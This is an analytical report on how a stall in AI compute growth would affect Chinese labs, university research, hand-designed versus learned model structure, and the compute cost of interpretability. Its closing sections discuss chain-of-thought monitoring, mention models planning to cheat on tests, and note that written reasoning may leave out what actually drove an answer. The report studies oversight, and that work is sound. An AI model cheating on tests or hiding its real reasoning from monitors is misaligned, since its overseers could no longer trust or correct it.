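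These lags are roughly what a laboratory with a tenth of the compute might expect if it used the same methods as the leaders. Suppose that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and that better algorithms, available to everyone at once, add a factor of 3 to 10. The leaders' effective compute then grows 15- to 50-fold a year, and a tenfold shortage puts a laboratory ln(10)/ln(15) ≈ 0.85 years (10 months) behind at the lower rate and 0.59 years (7 months) behind at the higher. CAISI's estimate falls within that range and Raschka's is well below it. The calculation is crude, since the tenfold figure describes total spending, not training runs. Chinese laboratories seem to have at least kept up with the leaders' methods, but the calculation doesn't show whether they invented or copied them.

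### Universities

Universities have been short of compute for longer, and export rules did not cause the shortage. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models. Among those in the top quarter for training compute in their time, the share made by academic laboratories fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. In 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams did.

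Academics withdrew most from the topics where compute mattered most. Besiroglu and colleagues counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts from 2012 to 2021 across the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, which had about 1.2 million publications. A 10 percent rise in such terms was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. The fall was 2.76 percent in language modelling and 2.18 percent in machine translation. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, 16 came from industry alone and one from universities alone.

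Many academics turned to studying models that companies had already trained. After Google released BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3 percent of the conference's papers. Other academics chose topics that needed less compute. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large firms and the 50 top-ranked universities increased their presence after deep learning took off in 2012, while other universities lost ground.

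The figures describe a period that ended in 2022, before the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT. They also show a correlation, and compute is only one possible cause. Companies hired many academics away with higher salaries, and a topic that companies find profitable tends to attract both more chips and more industry researchers. Some academics may have left crowded topics because they offered fewer new insights. Besiroglu and colleagues also measured a topic's need for compute only indirectly, by counting words in abstracts.

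### Restricted chips, borrowed outputs and talent

The export controls are an imperfect test of how laboratories work with less compute. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until the United States extended the ban in October 2023, so V3 shows only what a laboratory did with slightly weakened chips. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) found in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that Chinese laboratories still depend on Nvidia. Their best guess is that the laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models. Z.ai did train a 16-billion-parameter image model entirely on domestic chips, but its largest models are probably 10 to 100 times bigger. The companies also rent chips from cloud providers, and the postings don't show how much of that compute is abroad. Smuggling adds an unknown amount, so outsiders can't say exactly how short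 of compute these companies are.

Some of these laboratories' efficiency may come from training on the outputs of their rivals' stronger models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Denain and Wu cite its claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI thinks these exchanges could amount to 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion are enough to pass on much of R1's ability to a smaller model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs nearly matched R1 on a set of mathematics problems (92.8 percent against 97.3) but fell well short on graduate-level science questions (49.1 percent against 71.5). Epoch AI's tentative guess is that training on a rival's outputs narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it.

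Talent and policy also differ between China and the United States. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Chinese job postings ask for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 in American ones, though the Chinese figure rises to 3.4 without the postings that name no minimum. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency to government priorities as well as scarce compute and capital. DeepSeek might therefore have worked on efficiency even with plenty of chips. The leading American laboratories may work on it just as hard, but they publish much less, so outsiders have no proper comparison group.

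### Nobody ahead to copy

The most serious difficulty in predicting a worldwide plateau is that laboratories short of compute learn from those with more. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for o1. DeepSeek knew before it began that the approach could work, which alone would have saved it from testing many alternatives.

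If followers copied many ideas instead of searching for them, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and they consider three companies too few to settle the question. Companies with plenty of compute can also get ideas from those with less, for example by reading DeepSeek's reports.

If compute stopped growing everywhere, the leaders would no longer be running larger experiments for others to learn from. Other laboratories could keep copying earlier work for a while, and universities could keep studying models that companies had already released. The speed at which Chinese laboratories have caught up is therefore a poor guide to how quickly anyone would find new methods without growth in compute.

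DeepSeek's work on arithmetic and communication is better evidence, because DeepSeek had to test much of it without a public example. Its engineers describe V3 as the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model, and they prepared for it with trials of about a trillion tokens on the two smaller models. Other laboratories could do similar work during a hardware plateau, but the savings are limited. V4 already stores its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, which can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit, and once code hides all the communication delay, it cannot save any more time that way.

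## Comparisons of hand-designed and learned structure

DeepSeek and the other laboratories short of chips kept the Transformer. A lasting hardware plateau might push researchers further, towards hand-designed structure, which is human knowledge of a problem built into a system instead of learned from data. How likely that is depends on why researchers moved away from such structure while compute was growing.

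### The bitter lesson and its premise

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant search and learning. He described a pattern that had repeated across fields. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps immediately and is satisfying. Later the system stops improving, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way, until somebody makes a breakthrough with a simpler method that uses far more compute.

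Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat Kasparov in 1997 and dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest of the 1970s, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-made detectors of edges and shapes, though Sutton notes that the networks kept a few built-in assumptions, including convolution.

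Sutton attributes the success of learned methods over hand-designed ones to the exponentially falling cost of computation. He says most researchers work as if their compute were constant, in which case human knowledge "would be one of the only ways to improve performance." A plateau would make that assumption true. But his point is about how to improve a system, and a learned method that already wins at today's level of compute would still win if compute stayed there. A plateau would protect only the hand-designed methods that learned ones have not yet overtaken.

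Suppose that a hand-designed method currently needs g times less compute than a learned one, and that this advantage shrinks in proportion to C^(−δ) as compute C grows. The learned method catches up when compute has grown by a factor of

g^(1/δ).

If a hand-designed method starts with a tenfold advantage, compute has to grow about 3,700-fold before a learned method catches up. This assumes δ = 0.28, the rate at which the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer changed in Gundlach's experiments. Catching up takes six years if compute grows fourfold a year and 20 years if it grows 1.5-fold a year. If compute stops growing, the hand-designed method stays ahead. A plateau would not help the LSTM, because the Transformer was already about eight times as efficient in very small models.

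### Ideas that suit the hardware

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives another reason why some methods win. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Most of the components of deep neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled large matrix multiplications badly, and researchers took about two more decades to accept the approach. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

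Hand-designed systems have also benefited from luck. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research focused on writing down knowledge as logical rules. Hooker links this approach's long popularity to LISP and Prolog, programming languages that handled such rules well and neural networks poorly.

Hooker's example of a design that current hardware puts at a disadvantage is the capsule network, a computer vision design meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how parts form a whole. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which are tuned for matrix multiplication. Hooker admits that nobody can easily test whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks may simply be a worse design. The 2025 paper *Beyond Moore's Law* warns that in generative AI, chips tuned for Transformers could likewise lead developers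 to neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text.

If mainstream AI chips stopped improving, a chip for an unusual neural network would have more time to prove useful, as special-purpose chips did after 2005. But Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and said that it pays off only if it is used for more than three years. Developers who are short of money are unlikely to fund one for an idea with no customers.

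### Hooker on the decline of scaling

Hooker has since argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that larger models are becoming a poor investment. She points out that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion, and that Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B. She also found that a growing number of large models on a public leaderboard scored below the best small one. She explains that companies kept scaling anyway because a larger model is a safer proposal than a new training technique and fits a quarterly plan.

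These comparisons are weaker than they look. The small models are newer and benefit from better data and methods, so the comparison measures catch-up progress. A small model can also use a lot of compute by training on more text, so its parameter count doesn't show how much compute it used.

Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, adds that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss in its main training run, not its performance on particular tasks. She expects progress to come from compute used while a model is answering, from synthetic data and from better interfaces. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes her as saying that less reliable gains from compute make computer scientists' work "interesting again". By early 2026 she had raised $50 million for Adaption Labs, a company betting on this view. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*,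 reports her prediction that most laboratories will not quadruple the size of their models each year, because the architecture is close to saturation.

Training compute has kept growing since her 2024 essay. She was right that much of the recent progress came from outside the main training run, as reasoning models show. But her company's methods, such as choosing among small trained add-ons for each question, still rely on learning, so even if scaling ran out, human knowledge would not necessarily replace it.

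### Three things called structure

People use the word "structure" for three different things, and a plateau would affect them differently.

| Kind of structure | What the designer supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Facts about the problem | Rules for judging a chess position; the sounds of a language |
| Efficient architecture | A form of computation that needs fewer operations | Mixture of experts; sparse attention |
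| Hardware-specific code | A faster way to run the same operations on a particular chip | Blocks of data sized to fit the cache |

Sutton's argument is about domain knowledge, so it does not count against mixture of experts, which contains no facts about language and which developers adopted to use more compute. Some designs both encode domain knowledge and improve efficiency. A convolution passes a small filter across an image and applies the same numbers at every position. This encodes two facts about images, that nearby pixels are related and that the same object can appear anywhere in the image. It also needs far fewer parameters than connecting every pixel to every other.

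### Convolution and attention in image recognition

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known comparison of built-in and learned structure. Its Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence, with almost no built-in knowledge of space. The paper compares it with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, by training both on random subsets of a Google collection of 303 million labelled images. With 9 million images, the Transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute, but with 90 million or more it did better. It also learned some of the missing structure, since its internal codes for neighbouring patches became similar.

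This crossover depends on the amount of data, which a compute plateau would not reduce. In a separate test, Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave every network the full collection and varied only compute. The Transformers matched the ResNets with two to four times less compute. Hybrids, which put a convolutional network in front of a Transformer, did slightly better than pure Transformers at small compute budgets, but the difference vanished in larger models. These results suggest that a plateau at a high level of compute would give convolution little advantage.

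Later work showed that the ResNets had been a weak baseline. According to *CoAtNet* (2021), a network combining convolution and attention reached 88.56 percent accuracy on ImageNet, against 88.55 for the largest Vision Transformer of 2020. The Transformer trained on 23 times as much data. It was also 2.3 times larger and trained for 2.2 times as many steps, so the combined network probably needed about a fifth of the compute. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that a modernised convolutional network matched or beat Swin Transformers of similar size, even after training on a large dataset. Swin Transformers restrict attention to local windows, so both networks had built-in structure.

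The largest test came from Google DeepMind. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained purely convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images and compared them with published Vision Transformers trained on 3 billion. They estimated the training time of each on two generations of Google's AI chip, the TPU.

| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Core-hours on TPU v4 | Core-hours on TPU v3 |
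|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 | about 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 | over 500,000 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that the result reinforces the bitter lesson, because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The last two columns also show a small hardware lottery. Among the three models with nearly equal accuracy, the convolutional network needed the least compute time on the newer chip, which its developers had optimised it for, and the most on the older one. A difference of 10 or 20 percent between architectures can therefore come entirely from the chip.

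### Symmetry

Built-in structure has done better where the knowledge it encodes is exact. A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way, so that rotating a set of colliding objects rotates the predicted motion. Sutton included symmetry among the things researchers should stop building in. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested his advice in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* by comparing Transformers with and without built-in symmetry on a benchmark of interacting rigid bodies.

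The equivariant models needed fewer training examples than the ordinary ones. The ordinary models could close that gap by also training for long enough on transformed copies of the examples, but the equivariant models did better at every compute budget tested. This would matter if hardware scaling stalled, because extra training can make up for missing examples only when there is compute to spare.

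For images, by contrast, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that Transformers can end up more equivariant than convolutional networks after training, and that the size of the model and dataset can matter more than the architecture. One reason is that other parts of a convolutional network partly break the symmetry its designers intended. Photographs usually have a right way up, so they lack the exact rotational symmetry of the laws of motion. Brehmer and colleagues tested a single physical problem, so their result supports built-in symmetry in scientific modelling but is little evidence about language.

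### Filtering training data

Human judgement can also enter through the training data. Developers filter web text with rules or trained classifiers that reflect a view of what good text is, and the benefit of this filtering seems to shrink as compute grows.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) showed this for models that match images with captions. The experiment used a popular filter to keep the best tenth of 128 million image–caption pairs. When training covered 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million samples, the unfiltered collection did better. By then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and was learning little more from it.

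Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found a similar crossover for language models. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest keeping 2.1 percent of the tokens. In a model with 15 million parameters, the raw sample did worse than four of the five filtered versions and seemed unlikely to catch up. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw sample beat all five after enough training. The larger models even benefited from documents with randomly shuffled words, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

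Raw text needs more training to overtake filtered text as the collection grows. With a billion-parameter model, it took about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that for the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens it would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training runs. Training compute would reach that level in under five years if it grew fivefold a year, and in about 19 years if it grew 1.5-fold a year.

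If compute stayed at today's level, filtering would therefore keep its value at the frontier. This is the clearest case of a plateau preserving the value of human judgement. But the projection extends from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion and covers only one filter. It also leaves out synthetic data, which could move the crossover in either direction or remove it.

### Chess after the bitter lesson

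Chess is one of Sutton's main examples, but its later history does not clearly favor either hand-designed or learned structure. Until 2020, the open-source program Stockfish combined a fast search with a hand-written evaluator, a long list of rules about features such as pawns and king safety. Its main rival, Leela Chess Zero, started with only the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and ran a large neural network on GPUs.

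In 2020 Stockfish's developers adopted a small neural network of a type that Yu Nasu had invented two years earlier for shogi, or Japanese chess. A move changes the position of only one or two pieces, so the program can update the first layer's previous results instead of recalculating them in full. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

The search around it still uses many hand-written shortcuts. One, late move reduction, ranks the possible moves by how promising they look and searches the lower-ranked ones less deeply, returning to any that turn out better than expected. Stockfish beat Leela in the final of a leading computer chess championship that autumn, with 18 wins, 9 losses and 73 draws, and in the next final, with 14 wins, 8 losses and 78 draws. It has won every main event of that championship since.

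In Stockfish, a learned network replaced the domain knowledge, which was a set of rules about what makes a good position. The efficient architecture and hardware-specific code stayed, as did the hand-written search, which Sutton would count as a general method because it uses compute well. Stockfish's network has also learned from data that Leela produced, so a program that runs on a laptop gets part of its strength from one that uses far more compute. A small, carefully engineered system may need training data from a large learned one.

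### A forecast of a slowdown

In its 2022 report *AI and Compute*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) predicted that compute growth would soon slow and that researchers would turn to methods designed for specific applications. CSET expected the slowdown because of the cost of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and congestion when thousands of processors exchange data. Its example of this approach was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made great progress on an old problem in biology without record amounts of compute. CSET recommended that governments spend more on training researchers and rely less on outspending rivals on chips.

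CSET's follow-up, *Summary of Scaling AI*, found signs that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly at the start of the 2020s. A fuller summary of the same work estimated that a billion-dollar version of one model would pass only about 80 percent of a test and a trillion-dollar version 90 percent. Inventive users had already done better with existing models.

The slowdown did not last. The largest 2020 model in CSET's comparison used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model from 2012, equivalent to 5.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. CSET identified real obstacles but underestimated how much companies would pay to overcome them, and its prediction about research methods has not been properly tested.

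AlphaFold has since moved towards learned structure. The 2020 version contained a component whose predictions did not depend on how the protein was rotated. Google DeepMind dropped that component from AlphaFold 3 in 2024 and trained the system on randomly rotated examples instead. The change does not show what the designers would have done with less compute, and AlphaFold 3 still uses biological knowledge, such as comparisons between related proteins.

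### What a plateau would favour

Hardware-specific code would probably benefit first. It saves compute at any scale, engineers can check that it gives the right answers, and testing it doesn't require retraining a large model. The chip's peak rate still limits the gains.

Efficient architecture has the strongest evidence as a lasting response to stalled hardware scaling. DeepSeek turned to efficient designs when chips were short, the combined vision networks saved compute, and Stockfish's small network beat a larger one. These designs leave the content of the answer to learning, so they do not become a handicap when data is plentiful. Researchers would still have to find new designs with fewer large trial runs.

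The case for a general return to domain knowledge is weak. Domain knowledge helps where examples are scarce, where a rule holds exactly, or where a budget is too small for a model to learn the structure unaided. Many scientific and industrial problems meet one of these conditions, so CSET's prediction may prove right for them. Few of the conditions apply to frontier language models, which train on trillions of words, and nobody knows exact rules for meaning. The exception is the choice of training data, where human judgement would keep its advantage for longer.

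A plateau in the stock of chips would leave less compute for experiments than a cap on the size of single training runs, so it would favour code that engineers can test with little compute and knowledge that needs no experiment to confirm.

### When AI systems do the designing

Sutton observed that time spent building in knowledge is not spent on methods that use more compute. AI agents that write and test code weaken this trade-off, because a laboratory could have them tune the same operation for several chips while its staff work on something else. Agents could also reduce the effect of the hardware lottery. Writing fast code for an unusual design such as a capsule network used to require scarce specialists, but an agent could attempt it using some chip time.

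The evidence that AI can automate research is strongest for small, checkable improvements, such as those agents made in *TasteVal*. Designing a new architecture is harder to automate because somebody still has to show that it works at full scale, which takes compute that would be scarce during a plateau.

Agents could also write domain knowledge into thousands of narrow applications that never justified a specialist's salary. Nobody has measured whether this works better than giving the same problems to a general model. Structure that agents discover by trial and error would not contradict Sutton, who wanted the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us". People might find this structure no easier to understand than what a network learns on its own, because no person designed it.

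## The cost of interpretability when compute is scarce

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Most of its methods start from a trained model. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the signals inside one layer into separate features that people can name. Researchers have to train a new one for each layer of each model they study.

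Interpretability work would stay useful for longer if models changed more slowly. Suppose a team needs nine months to build tools for a new model. The tools are useful for three months if the laboratory replaces the model after a year, and for 27 months, nine times as long, if it replaces the model after three years. Herbst, Wermter and Lee write in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) that interpretability research "has struggled to keep pace" with the growing complexity of models. Nobody has tested whether it would catch up if models changed more slowly.

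A plateau in compute would slow the growth of models, but it might not slow changes in their design. Laboratories have kept the Transformer since 2017, partly because adding compute to it worked so well. Without that option, they would have more reason to try new designs, as DeepSeek did with compressed memory and sparse attention. Interpretability tools made for existing designs might not work on the new ones.

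The opposing argument is that an interpretable design usually needs extra compute to reach the same capability as an ordinary one. While compute is growing, a laboratory can make up the difference by buying more chips. If compute stopped growing, the laboratory would have to accept a weaker model or wait for better algorithms.

### How long an overhead takes to recover

Suppose an interpretable model needs ten times the compute of an ordinary one. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of r each year, a laboratory with fixed compute would have to wait

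ln(10) / ln(r) years

before its interpretable model matched the ordinary model of today. At 3 times a year, a common estimate from published models, the wait is 2.1 years. At 1.5 times a year, it is 5.7 years. The slower rate may be closer to what a plateau would allow, because experiments would also be short of compute.

| Overhead | Compute grows 5× a year, algorithms improve 3× | Fixed compute, algorithms improve 3× | Fixed compute, algorithms improve 1.5× |
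|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.3 years | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10× | 0.9 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 100× | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| 1,000× | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 17.0 years |

The table assumes that new algorithms help both designs equally, so a rival using the ordinary design would stay ahead by the same factor of compute throughout. At the slope Whitfill and colleagues measured, having a tenth of the training compute makes a model's time horizon about 2.8 times shorter.

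### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has made the most thorough attempt to build an interpretable language model. Neurons in ordinary models are hard to interpret because most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. One likely cause is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent polysemanticity by leaving each neuron only a few connections.

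Researchers trained small Transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and kept fewer over the first half of training, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the signals at each point in the network to be active at once.

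The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss. Removing only the circuit's parts severely damaged performance.

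The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The team correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

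These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of comparable capability, which puts them in the bottom two rows of the table. Much of the gap comes from the hardware, because GPUs multiply matrices in solid blocks and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with its matrix circuits but only about 60 trillion with the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could only narrow the gap, because it would need extra space for wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit.

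Gao and colleagues suggest building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If the overhead stayed the same at that size, one such model would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6 to 60 percent of the compute used for Grok 4. A laboratory with a fast-growing stock of chips could soon spare that much compute for research, but one whose stock had stopped growing might have to give up a frontier model.

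A plateau would also remove one way of improving the method. When the team widened a model but kept the same number of nonzero weights, the model became more capable and easier to interpret. But wider models take more compute, and the team could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists that limit and the large amount of compute needed for training as unsolved.

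Interpreting the circuits also takes labour. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three they studied by hand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated part of the work. Their program sets one weight to zero, records where the model's predictions change, and has a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. It then tests the rule on new text. The rules passed this test for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 percent in another sparse model, against 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models.

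### Cheaper ways to make a model readable

Another approach is to convert an ordinary model after training, so that users still run the efficient version and only researchers need the sparse one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices,

W ≈ A × B,

and treat each column of A, with the matching row of B, as a unit they can switch off and study. Their method matched the accuracy of methods that train a replacement network, using less than 1 percent as much data, and usually found circuits with fewer connections. They have replaced every attention and feed-forward matrix at once only in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. In a 27-billion-parameter model they replaced one matrix.

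Conversion can also change what researchers are studying. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports making the attention in a trained GPT-2 model sparse. On two tasks, only 40 to 50 percent of the most important attention heads were the same before and after. An explanation of the sparse version may therefore be partly wrong about the original.

A plateau that capped single training runs would leave compute free for converting and studying finished models, but a model designed to be interpretable from the start would have to fit its overhead under the cap. If the stock of chips were frozen instead, both kinds of research would compete for compute with other experiments and with users.

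Developers can also limit how many neurons are active at once, instead of how many weights are nonzero. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer, the part of a Transformer that processes each token separately, had 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active could pass on a signal. A language model then described what made a neuron respond and used the description to predict when the neuron would respond to new text. The predictions were right 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing.

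The sparse model's feed-forward layers were eight times as wide as the ordinary model's. A program can skip inactive neurons when it writes the output, but it still has to calculate all 8,192 to find the top eight, so those layers need about four times as much arithmetic. This takes much less computation than weight sparsity, but the experiment used a tiny model and very simple text.

The approach with the lowest overhead comes from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model with an extra layer between the main network and the output. The layer expresses the network's result as a sum of contributions from named concepts, plus a remainder for whatever the concepts do not cover. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output. The layer holds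 4 percent of the model's parameters, and its overhead did not grow with scale in tests over three orders of magnitude of compute. The concepts also matched human labels better in larger models.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison does not isolate the effect of interpretability, because the models also differ in data and training methods. Guide Labs also had to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts and label over a trillion tokens with them. The design explains much less than a weight-sparse model does, because it identifies which concepts led to an output but not how the main network arrived at those concepts. So far, methods with low overhead have given shallower explanations.

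### Are efficient models easier to interpret?

Interpretability would require no extra compute if the designs that save compute also made models easier to understand. Mixture of experts is the most promising case, because each expert might take on a clearer role than the parts of an ordinary model. Herbst and colleagues tested this on 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of computer code. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier that could use only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough to identify a concept, the model probably has a neuron devoted to it.

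In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly enough to detect a concept, while ordinary models usually needed several. OLMoE, which activates about one billion parameters per token, did better than the ordinary OLMo model with seven billion. The effect was stronger in models that use a smaller share of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B (about 6 percent), than in Mixtral (25 percent). This evidence suggests that the trend towards sparser models already makes them easier to interpret, and that a hardware plateau would help more if it pushed developers further in that direction. However, the test may favour mixture-of-experts models, because Herbst and colleagues picked the best layer and expert for each concept, and these models have far more experts to choose from.

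Other researchers doubt that the experts as a whole have clear roles. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) compared which experts different models used for the same question. The overlap was about 60 percent, no higher than for different questions. In the deeper layers, unrelated texts activated nearly the same experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that stays the same across subjects.

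These findings can both be true, since single neurons could be easy to interpret even if the choice of expert is not. But that choice is the easiest thing for an outsider to observe, and according to *RouterInterp* (2026), the evidence that it can be made somewhat readable comes from models with more experts than is best for saving compute. Efficiency and interpretability seem to improve together up to a point, after which a laboratory would again have to use more compute to gain interpretability.

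### Written reasoning as a free by-product

Current reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them to do this because it improves the answers. People and other models can also read the chain of thought, for example to check whether the model planned to cheat on a test. This gives developers some oversight for little extra compute, though the text may leave out what influenced the answer.

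In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations called monitoring models' written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the argument that, on hard enough tasks, models need the written steps to reach the answer, so the steps reveal how they got there. But developers could lose this opportunity if they changed the rewards used in training or adopted designs that reason without words. Both changes can save compute, so a hardware plateau would make them more attractive.

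Making a model's reasoning easier to monitor can already take more compute. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasons for longer can match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but the extra reasoning uses more chip time. A laboratory short of chips might prefer the larger model with shorter reasoning.

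### Experiments on shorter reasoning

Developers can reduce the compute used for reasoning by rewarding short chains of thought. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this: cutting off answers at a fixed length, giving a target length in the prompt, and rewarding answers that were shorter than others to the same question. They tested 15 combinations of method, target length and model, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

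They measured faithfulness by asking other models to predict how the trained model would answer a similar question, with and without its chain of thought. If a is the share of correct predictions,

faithfulness = (a with reasoning − a without) / (1 − a without).

The score is the share of the possible gain in prediction accuracy that the reasoning provides. If predictions are right 60 percent of the time without the reasoning and 72 percent with it, the score is 0.12/0.40 = 30 percent. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In the worst cases, shortening the reasoning by about 70 percent lowered the score from 38 to 21 percent. But when one method shortened another model's reasoning by 65 percent, the score rose from 30 to 33 percent.

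Most of the losses came from models answering the same question less consistently, which no chain of thought could make up for, and length mattered less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading hints to questions and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a hint had changed the answer. The monitor mostly kept this ability, except when they compressed the reasoning very heavily.

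If hardware stalled, laboratories would be tempted to shorten their models' reasoning. Reasoning that is 65 percent shorter lets the same chips produce about 2.9 times as many answers, roughly equal to a year of algorithmic progress if algorithms improve threefold annually. The results suggest that laboratories could get much of this gain and keep the reasoning readable, if they checked for damage. However, all the models were small, and the training used only competition mathematics.

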